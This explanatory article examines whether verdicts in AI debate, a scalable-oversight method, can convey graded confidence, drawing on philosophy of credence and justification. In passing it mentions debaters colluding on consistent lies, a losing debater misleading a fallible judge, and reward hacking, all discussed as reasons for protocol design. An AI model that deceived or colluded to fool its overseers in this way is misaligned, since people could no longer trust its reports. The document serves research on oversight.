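# Whether the verdict of an AI debate can express graded confidence in a claim

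## How an AI debate reaches its verdict

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors could not settle alone. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue about a claim before a judge, who decides which of them has won. The judge may be a person or a weaker AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then researchers at OpenAI, proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It belongs to the field of scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

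The judge outputs a verdict, which by default is only the winner's name. Someone who has to act on the disputed claim usually also wants to know how confident to be in it. Whether a verdict can convey this, alone or with a number the judge reports beside it, depends first on how the debate works.

In AI research, "debate" can also mean methods in which several models discuss a question in rounds and then vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes these from debates before a judge, which are the only kind relevant here.

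### The game

Two debaters see the same question and each states an answer, which may be the same as the other's. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The reward is zero-sum, meaning one debater gains what the other loses, so each does best by making its own victory as probable as possible. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, but saw that the two could then collude on a consistent set of lies.

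"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

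The debaters follow a single line through a very large tree of possible arguments, without listing everything that bears on the choice, such as the beaches or the summer temperatures. If both are strong and pick their best moves, the end of that line is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening was better. A debater can therefore win by refuting just one of the opponent's points. That rule works badly for a case made of many weak pieces of evidence, where one bad piece should only slightly weaken the case. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater overstated their confidence in it. They add that this needs experiments, since people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

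AI debate depends on the hypothesis that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." A liar has to keep a false story consistent with whatever the opponent brings up, while the honest debater needs to find only one inconsistency. If the hypothesis holds, telling the truth is the best strategy, and a model trained by debating itself should gradually adopt it. Irving and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

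"AI safety via debate" reports a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. Part of that gain came from a rule that made the liar commit to one false digit in advance; without the rule, the figure was 74.4%. The classifier scored each debater's digit and the higher score won, so the verdict was the same whether the lead was narrow or huge.

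Most recent papers define a less symmetrical game. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a proposer chooses and defends a yes-or-no label, a responder tries to refute it, and the two have exactly opposite losses. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), the judge's procedure outputs a payoff between −1 and 1 for one debater, and the other receives its negative. This payoff is a reward, and the definition attaches no degree of belief to it. Elasky and colleagues relax the opposition further by letting their critic agree with the proposer, and both can win.

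### What the PSPACE result proves

The best-known theoretical argument for debate replaces the human judge with a fast algorithm. It takes in the question and the debaters' statements and outputs a single bit, true or false. "Fast" here means polynomial time: the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, such an algorithm can answer only fairly easy questions. If one debater may hand it a solution to check, it can also deal with questions whose answers are hard to find and easy to verify. If a second debater may reply, the reach grows again, and so on with each further statement. Write H for the judge, q for the question and x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the statements. Alice, who argues for "yes", can force a win exactly when

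∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

She can make an opening statement that leaves her an answer to any reply from Bob, and that answer leads the judge to accept no matter how Bob responds to it.

Debate can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory given unlimited time, if the number of statements may grow polynomially with the length of the question. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate over how many primes lie in a range too large for the judge to count them itself. Alice states the total and the number in the lower half, which together imply the number in the upper half. If her total is false, the count for at least one half is also false, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half he chose, and after a manageable number of halvings a single number remains, which the judge can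 test for primality.

The theorem shows that a weak judge can get the right answer to very hard questions if both debaters play perfectly. It relies on strong assumptions: the questions have yes-or-no answers, the debaters have unlimited computing power, and the judge makes no errors in the small checks it performs. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) refines the theory in the same setting, with one side arguing for 0 and the other for 1. It requires that the honest side can always force the correct outcome, and shows that the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. A verdict of 0.7 would have no meaning in such a proof, because the correct answer is always either 0 or 1 and a correct protocol must output it.

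Theorists use probabilities when they allow for a judge whose answers vary. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) defines a protocol as correct if the honest side wins clearly more than half the time, whichever answer is right. These probabilities describe how reliable the procedure is on a question whose answer is fixed, so they do not express any doubt that the evidence leaves open.

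Systematic mistakes are worse than random ones. Lechner and colleagues study a learner that sees only the judge's verdicts, never the true answers. They construct cases in which the learner makes at most d mistakes when the judge is always right, but at least some fixed multiple of d × k mistakes when the verdict may be wrong in k rounds. A few wrong verdicts can therefore cause a much larger number of mistakes by the learner.

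### What verdicts are for

Most research on debate treats the verdict as a training reward. The judge picks a winner, the developer's training procedure reinforces whatever the winner did, and over many debates the model should learn that honest answers are rewarded. After training, users can take the model's answer without holding a debate. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) use this plan to argue for the safety of an AI research assistant. One of their stated assumptions is that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough.

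*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment that trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a second copy criticised each solution and a weaker model judged. The judge voted eight times on every exchange. If six votes went to the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The 0.75 measures how consistently one weak model votes on the same transcript, although it resembles a graded verdict, meaning one that gives a number or a level instead of only a winner. If the judge has a blind spot, it may well give all eight votes to a wrong solution.

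A verdict that gives no degree of confidence may do little harm in training. Training needs correct answers to receive more reward than incorrect ones on average, and thousands of such verdicts can achieve that. But Elasky and colleagues point out that endorsing a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the rejection only withholds a reward.

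The other use of a verdict is to decide whether to rely on a particular answer. In the scheme of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, the debate still runs after training, without human feedback, and the user trusts the first debater's output unless the second points out a flaw. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people read debates about factual claims on COVID-19 and then judged the claims with 70.1% accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a person accepting a model's answer only after it has passed a series of checks, each with a bounded chance of letting a false claim through. In this use, a person has to decide what to do about a single claim and can't rely on an average over thousands of debates.

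### What a bare winner leaves out

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a new drug shortens an illness, and the evidence supports a 70% chance that it does. Two debaters argue the question before a judge. "Yes" is the better-supported answer, so the debater defending it should win, and the verdict should be "yes". The verdict would also be "yes" if the evidence supported a 99% chance. If side effects make the drug worth prescribing only when the chance is above 90%, the doctor needs to distinguish these two cases but cannot do so from the verdict. If the judge decided ten questions with 70% support, she would be right to choose "yes" each time, though about three of the claims would be false.

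Theorists tend to avoid the difficulty by asking about something definite. In their paper of 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues also use a drug as an example, but the claim in dispute is that a majority of studies find it effective. If two thirds do, the claim is simply true, and the dissenting third drops out of the answer. (The share of favourable studies is in any case a different thing from the probability that the drug works.)

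A loss can be just as hard to interpret. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) examines a protocol in which Alice must defend a majority claim of this sort. If she says that two thirds of the papers support her when there is no majority, she has miscounted at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support, so Bob can catch her by checking a few of them at random. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, Bob may show that her case depends on a single paper, and she loses for that reason even if her count is right. Alice's loss may thus mean that the claim is false, or that its support was too thin to verify by checking a few papers.

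The original rules allow one remedy, because a debater's answer can be any sentence, including "about 70%". The judge would then have to tell a good case for 70% from a good case for 60%. Another remedy is to let the judge give a score. Irving and colleagues considered scores between −1 and 1, but to discourage bad gambles rather than to express doubt. A debater who is losing under win-or-lose rules has a motive to gamble, perhaps by misleading the judge, and a score would penalise gambles that make the expected result worse. Irving and colleagues noted that it is unclear how to ask a person for such scores. It is also unclear what a score would mean, since it might represent the probability that the claim is true, how well the reasons support it, or how much evidence the judge has heard.

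### Credence, calibration and defeat

A *credence* is a person's or a system's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. Credences follow the rules of probability, so anyone with a credence of 0.7 that the drug works must have a credence of 0.3 that it does not.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how far a piece of evidence should move a credence. It is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Say that the doctor starts with a credence of 0.25 in the drug, which is odds of 1 to 3. A trial then reports a benefit. Such a report had a probability of 0.7 if the drug works and 0.1 if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is 7. The rule for updating is

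new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio = 1/3 × 7 = 7/3,

and odds of 7 to 3 are a credence of 0.7. The trial alone does not fix the result. A colleague who began at even odds would end at 7 to 1, or about 0.88, on the same evidence.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and how often claims turn out to be true. About 80% of the claims to which a well-calibrated judge gives 80% confidence are true. Calibration is a property of many verdicts taken together, so a single verdict can't be calibrated or miscalibrated. A calibrated judge isn't necessarily useful. If half the claims in a set are true, a judge who always says "50%" is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish the true claims from the false ones. Miscalibration can sometimes be detected without knowing the right answers. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) has a model debate itself, so each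 side's true chance of winning is 50%, and the model is overconfident if both sides give a higher figure. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges reported their confidence, and their highly confident judgments after a debate were more reliable than their less confident ones. This is encouraging but doesn't show that the judges were calibrated. Judges who were right 80% of the time when they said 99%, and 60% of the time when they said 70%, would show the same pattern.

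Debaters spend much of their time attacking each other's arguments. Philosophers call a successful attack a *defeater*, a consideration that removes the support an argument gave to its conclusion. For example, a debater might argue that a drug works because patients who received it in a trial recovered faster than the others. A *rebutting* defeater, such as a second, larger trial that finds no effect, supports the opposite conclusion. An *undercutting* defeater, such as evidence that the patients who received the drug were younger and would have recovered faster anyway, breaks the link between the reason and the conclusion. The first trial then no longer counts in the drug's favour, but the patients' ages are not evidence that the drug is useless.

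The doctor's final credence depends on the type of defeater. If the undercutting defeater completely discredits the first trial, that trial's likelihood ratio becomes 1 instead of 7, and her credence returns to its initial 0.25. If instead the second trial's result is 14 times more probable for a useless drug than for a working one, and the two trials err independently, the odds that the drug works fall from 7:3 to 1:6, a credence of about 0.14. In both cases the debater who argued against the drug wins, and the verdict is "no".

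## What a degree of confidence could be a degree of

If the judge has to add a number to her verdict on the drug, she might write "0.7". Anyone who relies on that number needs to know what it measures. AI debate researchers have not agreed on an answer, and most of the proposed answers come from philosophers thinking about belief, courts and lotteries.

### Four readings of a graded verdict

The number could be the judge's credence in the claim after the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* explains how to measure a credence with bets. The judge's credence is 0.7 if she would pay at most 70 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the claim is true and nothing otherwise. Her credence depends on everything she believes, including what she believed before the debate.

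A degree of confidence could instead be the claim's degree of justification, meaning how well the available reasons support it. This differs from a credence, which a person can hold for bad reasons or none. A degree of justification is relative to a set of reasons, which in a debate are the arguments in the transcript plus whatever background knowledge the judge may take for granted. If two judges with the same transcript and background knowledge arrive at different degrees, at least one of them has made a mistake.

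The number could also measure the weight of evidence, which is how much relevant evidence the judge has heard. The economist John Maynard Keynes introduced this idea in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence adds to the weight whether it raises or lowers the probability of the claim. Weight has no standard unit, so a judge who reports 0.7 in this sense has to explain what a score of 1 would mean, perhaps having heard the evidence from every trial run on the drug.

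Lastly, a win share is how often the side defending the claim wins when the debate is run many times with the same debaters, judge and rules. The reward of 0.75 in the Google DeepMind experiment resembled a win share, although all the votes behind it were on a single transcript.

### How the readings come apart

If a judge always names the side she finds likelier, a claim to which she assigns a probability of 0.7 and one to which she assigns 0.51 will both win every debate, giving each a win share of 100%.

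Judges are less steady than that, but their unsteadiness doesn't turn win shares into probabilities. Suppose a judge's estimate follows a bell curve across runs, with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The claim wins whenever her estimate is above 0.5, which happens in about 98% of runs. If the standard deviation doubles to 0.2, the win share drops to about 84%, though the evidence for the claim is no weaker.

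The win share would match the probability if the judge randomized her verdicts, answering "yes" seven times in ten when her credence is 0.7. But this would make her less accurate. If 70% of those claims were true, she would be right in 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of debates, while a judge who always picked the more likely side would be right in 70%.

Weight can also differ when credence is the same. Two debates about the drug could both end at 0.5. In one, nobody has tested the drug, so the debaters have no evidence to present and the judge stays at her initial even odds. In the other, a large trial with a likelihood ratio of 20 supports the drug, and an equally good trial with a likelihood ratio of 1/20 counts against it. Her odds are 1 × 20 × 1/20 = 1, which is again a credence of 0.5, but she has heard far more evidence.

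The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a neater pair of cases. Sophia knows almost nothing about wine, and gives 0.5 to the claim that a Schilcher, an Austrian speciality, is a white wine. She also gives 0.5 to heads on a coin that she knows to be fair. The first 0.5 represents complete ignorance and the second substantial knowledge. The difference affects how a person should respond to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, someone who is certain that the coin is fair should still give 0.5 to another head, while someone who began by treating every possible bias as equally likely should give it 11/12.

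One remedy is to report an interval. Sophia would assign the interval from 0 to 1 to the wine claim and the single point 0.5 to heads. If a claim has the interval from a to b, its negation has the interval from 1 − b to 1 − a. The width, b − a, shows how ignorant she is.

A credence can also differ from the strength of the case the judge has heard. Suppose only one in a hundred drugs of this kind works, and the only trial reports a benefit, with a likelihood ratio of 7. The odds that the drug works rise from 1:99 to 7:99, a credence of just under 7%. All the evidence in the debate supports the drug and nobody has rebutted it, yet the judge should still be about 93% confident that it doesn't work. A judge who isn't told whether to report a credence or the strength of the case may report either.

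### The lottery ticket and the gatecrasher

Two examples have dominated the argument over whether justification is a kind of probability. In one, you hold a ticket in a fair lottery with a thousand tickets and one winner. The draw has taken place, but you haven't heard the result. The probability that your ticket lost is 0.999, and nobody disputes that this should be your credence, but philosophers disagree about whether you may believe outright that it lost.

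If a probability of 0.999 is enough to justify believing that one ticket in a thousand-ticket lottery lost, it is enough to justify believing the same of each of the other 999. Together, these thousand beliefs entail that no ticket won, but you know that one did. Henry Kyburg, who described this paradox in 1961, accepted that all thousand beliefs are justified but denied that you can always combine justified beliefs into a single justified belief. Martin Smith, in *Four Arguments for Denying that Lottery Beliefs are Justified*, instead denies that the thousand beliefs are justified.

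Smith also has reasons that do not depend on the paradox. He argues that a belief resting only on the odds can never amount to knowledge, even if the draw is honest and the ticket did lose. By contrast, if you believe the staff meeting starts at two because a colleague said so, you know it as long as she is passing on correct information in the ordinary way. Smith also argues that you should be surprised when a justified belief turns out false, and a stranger's ticket winning is not surprising, since some ticket had to win. He thinks you should still have a credence of 0.999 that the ticket lost, but no belief either way, though you may flatly believe that it *very probably* lost.

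A stricter threshold would not avoid the problem. In a later paper Smith considers a hundred fair coin flips, where every possible sequence has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. For each sequence, the probability that it won't come up is higher than any threshold anyone would want to set, yet one of them will come up.

The other example comes from the philosopher L. J. Cohen's book *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). In the version that Smith gives in *Between Probability and Certainty* (2016), a hundred people attend a concert for which the organisers sold one ticket. Joe attended, and we know nothing else about him. The probability that he is a gatecrasher is 0.99, but courts in many jurisdictions would not find against him on this evidence alone. They could do so on a witness's unchallenged testimony that she saw him climb the fence, even though witnesses lie and make mistakes, so her testimony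 probably makes his guilt less than 99% likely. Cohen took such cases to show that proof in court is not a matter of mathematical probability.

If two AI debaters argued Joe's case, the one arguing against him would cite the ticket sales, and the other could only reply that somebody did pay. A judge reporting her credence in the accusation should write 0.99, but a judge reporting its degree of justification, as Smith understands it, should report none until someone offers evidence about Joe himself. The first debater could avoid this problem by defending the weaker claim that Joe is 99% *likely* to be a gatecrasher, but then the debaters would have nothing left to debate.

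### Whether justification is a probability

Smith calls the view he opposes the "risk minimisation conception". It holds that the likelier a claim is on the evidence, the more justification one has for believing it, and that a high enough probability is sufficient for justified belief. He finds this view in philosophers as different as Bertrand Russell, Roderick Chisholm and Laurence BonJour, often held without explicit argument. He does find one consideration in its favour compelling. Most philosophers accept that a justified belief can fall short of certainty, and it is hard to see what could justify such a belief other than high probability. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, defends the view against Smith and others, and argues that it also gives a plausible account of lottery cases.

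Its supporters have two replies to the gatecrasher case. They can say that our reluctance to condemn Joe is an unreasonable bias against statistics that we should unlearn, or they can deny that the witness leaves more room for error. Smith discusses the second reply in *What Else Justification Could Be* (2010), using a computer whose background colour depends on a random number. The background is blue for 999,999 numbers out of a million and red for the remaining one. The owner switches the computer on and leaves the room knowing only the odds. Bruce, who knows nothing about the odds, walks in and sees a blue screen. Smith thinks that Bruce is justified in believing that the screen is blue and the owner is not, although the owner's risk of error is smaller. But according to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, a person's evidence consists of what he knows. Bruce can see that the screen is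 blue, so this fact is part of his evidence, and its probability on that evidence is 1. Smith answers with a case in which the screen is red and Bruce hallucinates a blue one. Bruce then doesn't know that the screen is blue, but he seems just as entitled to believe it.

Smith's own proposal replaces probability with what he calls *normic support*. If the screen isn't blue although Bruce seems to see blue, something must explain the error, such as a hallucination or odd lighting. If the owner is wrong, nothing needs explaining, because the red number was as good a candidate as any other. The exact version of the proposal ranks all the ways the world could be by how normal they are. As Littlejohn (2020) states the condition in *Justification knowledge and normality*, a person has justification for believing a claim if and only if it is true in the most normal worlds in which her evidence holds.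 Support also comes in degrees. It is stronger the more abnormal the world would have to be for the evidence to hold and the claim to be false.

This invites a sceptical objection. Richard Foley noted that our evidence that a lottery ticket will lose seems as strong as our evidence that the room we have just left still contains furniture. If we give up the first belief, we seem to have to give up the second too. Smith replies that the evidence supports the two claims in different ways, because the furniture could not have vanished without some explanation, such as very fast burglars. He gives the same answer about a healthy person who might have a fatal heart attack tomorrow. The answer is less convincing in that case, since it depends on not regarding heart attacks as a lottery, and Smith admits that some everyday beliefs may fail his condition.

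In *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification* (2010), John Pollock, a philosopher who also built computer models of reasoning, gives a different argument against treating degrees of justification as probabilities. The usual rules of probability assign 1 to every necessary truth, including every theorem of mathematics. If degrees of justification obeyed those rules, everybody would have been completely justified in believing Fermat's conjecture before Andrew Wiles proved it. Pollock concludes that a degree of justification must depend on the arguments someone has actually produced, and he gives rules for computing it from them.

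Supporters of probability can partly answer this by following Daniel Garber's 1983 proposal to treat a mathematical claim as a single unanalysed sentence. The rules then no longer force its probability to be 0 or 1, but they still give 1 to every truth of elementary logic, including ones too long for anybody to check. Pollock's point applies directly to AI debate, where researchers often use mathematical questions. In the debate over the number of primes in a range, a reasoner without limits would have a credence of 0 or 1 before the first statement. A verdict of 0.8 on such a claim must be either a degree of justification or the credence of a judge with limited abilities.

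Christoph Lumer's chapter in *Argumentation and Inference* (2018) lists several things that make a justification stronger or weaker but are not reflected in the probability. They include how carefully someone carried out the reasoning, how much data it rests on, how thorough it was, and how trustworthy the method is. Two arguments can differ in all of these and still both conclude that a drug has a 70% chance of working.

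Lumer also separates confidence in a claim from a probability that is part of the claim. *Probabilistic Arguments In The Epistemological Approach To Argumentation* (2010) describes someone who hears from an expert that an event has probability p, but is only confident to degree q that this is right, perhaps because she has a bad memory. The same situation arises in an AI debate when a debater answers "about 70%". A judge who gives that answer a score of 0.9 is 90% confident that the drug has about a 70% chance of working, not 90% confident that it will work.

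Which side is right matters more for some uses of a verdict than for others. A verdict that reports only a credence suits the doctor deciding whether to prescribe the drug, who needs a probability whether or not it rests on bare statistics. It is less suited to someone who will accuse Joe or publish the claim as a fact, who may reasonably ask for more than a high probability.

### Scores that need not add up

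Glenn Shafer's theory of belief functions (1976), which builds on work by Arthur Dempster, gives a claim and its negation separate scores. The judge divides her evidence into a part that supports the claim, a part that supports its negation, and a part that supports neither. The three parts add up to 1. For a yes-or-no claim p, write Bel(p) for the first part and Bel(not-p) for the second. Then

Bel(p) + Bel(not-p) ≤ 1,

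and whatever is missing from 1 measures her ignorance.

Suppose a debater presents a trial in favour of the drug, and the judge thinks there is a 0.7 chance that the trial was sound. She would take a sound trial to prove that the drug works, and an unsound one to be no evidence either way. Then Bel(p) is 0.7, Bel(not-p) is 0, and she leaves 0.3 uncommitted. With a credence, she would have to divide that 0.3 between the drug working and not working. The theory also defines the *plausibility* of p as 1 − Bel(not-p), the part of the evidence compatible with p. Here it is 1, since nothing yet counts against the drug.

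If the other debater now shows that the trial was unsound, Bel(p) falls to 0 and Bel(not-p) stays at 0, which is a natural way to represent a complete undercutting defeater. A rebutting defeater would raise Bel(not-p). Belief functions also distinguish Sophia's two cases, assigning 0 to both red and white for the wine, and 0.5 to both heads and tails for the fair coin. Roughly, the uncommitted part shrinks as Keynes's weight of evidence grows, although it cannot fall below 0, while the weight can keep growing.

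One objection is that someone who bets on these scores will lose money. If she treats 0 as the fair price for a bet on the drug and also for a bet against it, she will give away both bets and have to pay out on one of them. Philippe Smets and Robert Kennes answered this objection in 1994 with a two-level version of the theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scores record support on one level, and the reasoner converts them into ordinary probabilities only when she has to act. A judge could likewise report both scores to show what the debate established and leave the conversion to whoever uses the verdict.

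### Three tests

Three questions help show what a judge's number measures when her instructions don't make this clear. Do the scores of a claim and its negation sum to 1? If two independent claims each score 0.8, what is the score of their conjunction? And what is the score before anyone has argued? The same questions apply to measures designed for debates, such as Gregor Betz's, which scores a claim by the share of coherent positions that contain it.

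| Reading | Claim and negation | Two independent claims at 0.8 | Before any argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence | Sum to 1 | 0.64 | The judge's starting credence |
| Justification as evidential probability | Sum to 1 | 0.64 | The probability on background evidence |
| Justification for Pollock or Smith | Need not sum to 1 | 0.8 | 0 for both |
| Belief function | Sum to 1 or less | 0.6 to 0.8 on the basic rules alone | 0 for both |
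| Weight of evidence | Always equal | No general rule | 0 |
| Win share | Sum to 1 if only the labels change | Not fixed by the two shares | Depends on how the judge breaks ties |

The negation test is the easiest to run, because the claim and its negation can be scored in separate debates. If a judge gives 0.8 to each, the scores can't be coherent credences. Someone who bet on them would pay 80 cents for each of two tickets, only one of which returns a dollar, and lose 60 cents whatever happened. But failing the test doesn't show that the judge was reporting something other than credences. She may have reported her credences badly, or the credences themselves may be incoherent, as people's degrees of belief often are. Passing also proves little, because win shares sum to 1 whenever the two debates differ only in which side is labelled "yes", and this doesn't make them probabilities of truth.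 Win shares can also fail the test because of speaking order. If the first speaker wins 60% of the time whatever it defends, the claim and its negation will each have a win share of 60% when defended by the first speaker.

In the conjunction test, credences in independent claims multiply, so two claims at 0.8 give a conjunction at 0.64. Pollock argues that degrees of justification can't work this way. A claim conjoined with itself should keep its score of 0.8, so a reasoner who multiplies must first check that the two claims aren't the same claim in different words. That check can take too long for complicated claims, and no procedure can always complete it. Pollock therefore gives a conjunction the score of its weakest part. Smith derives the same rule from normic support. The conjunction "p and q" is false if either claim is false, so the most normal way for it to be false is the more normal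 of those two failures. The conjunction is therefore exactly as well supported as the weaker claim.

The minimum rule is a poor guide to truth when a case has many parts. Ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.8, have only about an 11% chance of all being true, but the minimum rule still gives 0.8. Smith sees this problem in his own example. If you may believe of each healthy person that he won't soon have a fatal heart attack, the rule lets you believe that nobody in an arbitrarily large group of healthy people will. He does not find this clearly disastrous, but he stays neutral on whether justified beliefs always combine. Win shares fail more abruptly when claims are combined. If the judge always picks the likelier side, two independent claims that each have a probability of 0.7 will win every debate, but their conjunction will lose every debate because its probability is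 0.49.

The ignorance test concerns the score a claim gets before the debate has begun. Pollock assigns 0 when a claim and its negation are equally justified, so the untested drug and the drug with two equally good trials on opposite sides both get 0. His scale separates ignorance from a high probability but, like a credence, it does not record the weight of evidence. A credence also needs a starting value, and without evidence, 0.5 is neutral only for one way of dividing up the possibilities. Sophia gives 0.5 to Schilcher being white because she thinks that every wine is red or white. Once she hears of rosé, treating the possibilities equally gives white one third, although she has learned nothing about Schilcher. For the drug, "works" and "doesn't work" give a starting credence of 0.5, while "helps", "does nothing" and "harms" give one third. After the same trial, with a likelihood ratio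 of 7, a judge who started at 0.5 would be at 0.88 and one who started at one third would be at 0.78.

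## Degrees of justification from surviving objections

Much of a debate consists of objections and replies, so one way to measure how well a claim is justified is by how well it withstands objections. The simplest version of this measure has no degrees, and counts a claim as justified only if someone can answer every objection to it.

### An argument for debate from defeaters

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, gives an argument of this kind in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. The usual case for AI debate relies on factored cognition, the idea that people can settle hard questions by splitting them into easier ones. Demski doubted parts of that case and wanted an argument that didn't rely on factored cognition.

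Demski starts from a conjecture by Stuart Armstrong that if an option is bad by people's own values, some explanation would make them see this. He calls such an explanation a defeater, so a defeater can attack a whole proposal as well as a single argument. A judge with a reliable supply of defeaters could avoid the worst proposals. Training an AI to argue against proposals would not provide that supply, because the AI would also learn to make convincing objections to good ones. Demski therefore also assumes that every bad defeater has a defeater of its own, and so on at each level. In the discussion below the essay, he adds that an honest argument never has an honest defeater.

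Demski builds a game on these assumptions. One AI makes a proposal, then the two AIs take turns, and the debate may end at random after any turn. After each statement, the judge decides whether it looks decisive against the previous one, assuming it goes unanswered. A statement that looks decisive earns its speaker 1 point and loses the opponent 2, while conceding earns nothing. In Demski's example, someone asks what to do with a $100 bill they found. The first AI suggests a kitten. The second objects that the person's next apartment might not allow pets, and suggests donuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat donuts, and the second concedes. Each AI has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both finish on −1, even though the kitten has survived every objection. The points are training rewards and don't measure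 how good the proposal is.

The penalty is larger than the reward so that a losing player won't lie to win a point back. Let p be the chance that the debate stops right after a lie, and suppose the opponent refutes the lie whenever the debate continues. With a penalty of 1, the lie is worth 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is positive. With a penalty of 2, it is worth 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is negative when p is below one half.

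Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the argument fails in the worst case, where every argument in a debate, honest or not, has a defeater that would convince the judge. Nothing in the game then distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones, so no way of scoring the judge's decisions could make honesty the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither player would gain by abandoning alone. Shah expected that in such debates either the second player would concede whatever the first one said, or the defeaters would never end and the last speaker would win.

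Demski accepted this. He still thought it prudent to assume that a clever enough opponent could find a convincing reply to anything, but he suggested that false defeaters may be harder to find than true ones. This is close to the hypothesis of Irving and colleagues that lying is harder than refuting a lie. His payoffs indicate roughly how much harder it would have to be. A player who exposes a lie gains 1 point but loses 2 if the liar gets away with a false reply, so exposing the lie is worthwhile only if it is more than twice as likely to succeed as to fail. Demski admitted that this fallback concerns what AIs would learn in training rather than what perfect players would do. The exchange left him somewhat less confident in debate. Another commenter doubted even the fallback, because a misleading argument often takes much longer to refute than to state.

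In the same discussion, Demski said that his argument treats counterarguments as working or failing "in binary fashion". He granted that some are more likely to work on a fallible judge, but his argument doesn't account for this. A claim that has survived one weak objection therefore has the same status as one that has survived a hundred clever ones.

### Dung's rule for acceptable arguments

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the standard all-or-nothing theory in 1995. In this theory, whether an argument is acceptable depends only on which arguments attack which, not on their content. An argument A is acceptable relative to a set of arguments S if, for every argument that attacks A, some member of S attacks that attacker.

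Dung's strictest way of applying the rule works in steps. Accept every argument that nothing attacks, reject whatever the accepted arguments attack, accept any argument whose attackers are now all rejected, and repeat until nothing changes. Take the earlier drug example, with a reply added to the objection about the patients' ages:

- A: the drug works, because patients who received it in a trial recovered faster.
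- B: those patients were younger than the others.
- C: the ages that B relies on come from a different trial.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. Nothing attacks C, so the procedure accepts C, rejects B and accepts A. The trial then has the same status it would have had if nobody had mentioned ages.

In this theory, Shah's worst case can be represented as an endless sequence of arguments in which each one attacks the one before. The stepwise procedure cannot start, since every argument has an attacker. Dung also has more permissive rules, which accept a set of arguments if its members don't attack each other and together counter every attack on the set. The odd-numbered arguments form one such set and the even-numbered arguments form another, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either.

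If a debate follows a single line of objections and stops at a fixed length, nothing attacks the final statement. Dung's procedure, applied literally, would therefore always accept that statement and favour the last speaker. A judge can avoid this only by assessing the merits of the final statement, which requires some notion of how strong an argument is.

Davide Grossi and Sanjay Modgil proposed grades that stay close to Dung's rule and rely on counting attacks, without needing strengths. An argument passes at grade (m, n) if fewer than m of its attackers face fewer than n counterattacks from accepted arguments. Dung's rule is the case where m and n are both 1. If a debater has three separate replies to every objection, the claim passes a stricter test than it would with one reply to each. However, the grades don't form a single scale. One claim might have three replies to every objection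 except one, which has none, while another has one reply to each of several objections. Each claim then passes a test that the other fails.

### Pollock's weakest link and subtraction

John Pollock's rules for degrees of justification start from the strengths of arguments. In his 1995 theory, these strengths only determined which objections succeeded, so an objection weaker than its target had no effect. In *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification* (2001), he abandoned that view and let a weak objection lower its target's degree of justification without reducing it to zero. In later work, he still complained that most theories of defeasible reasoning ignore the fact that some arguments are better than others.

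His first rule, the weakest-link rule, extends the minimum that he uses for conjunctions to any argument that nobody has attacked:

strength = the minimum of the premises' degrees of justification and the strengths of the reasons used.

Pollock defends the rule with the example of an engineer who calculates the size of a girder from 100 independent measurements. If each measurement has a 0.99 probability of being right, the probability that all 100 are right is only about 0.37. Engineers rely on such calculations without hesitation, so Pollock concludes that strengths don't combine like probabilities. The example is weaker than it looks, because a girder can be strong enough even if a few measurements are slightly off. The engineer may therefore be relying on a much safer conclusion than the claim that all 100 are right.

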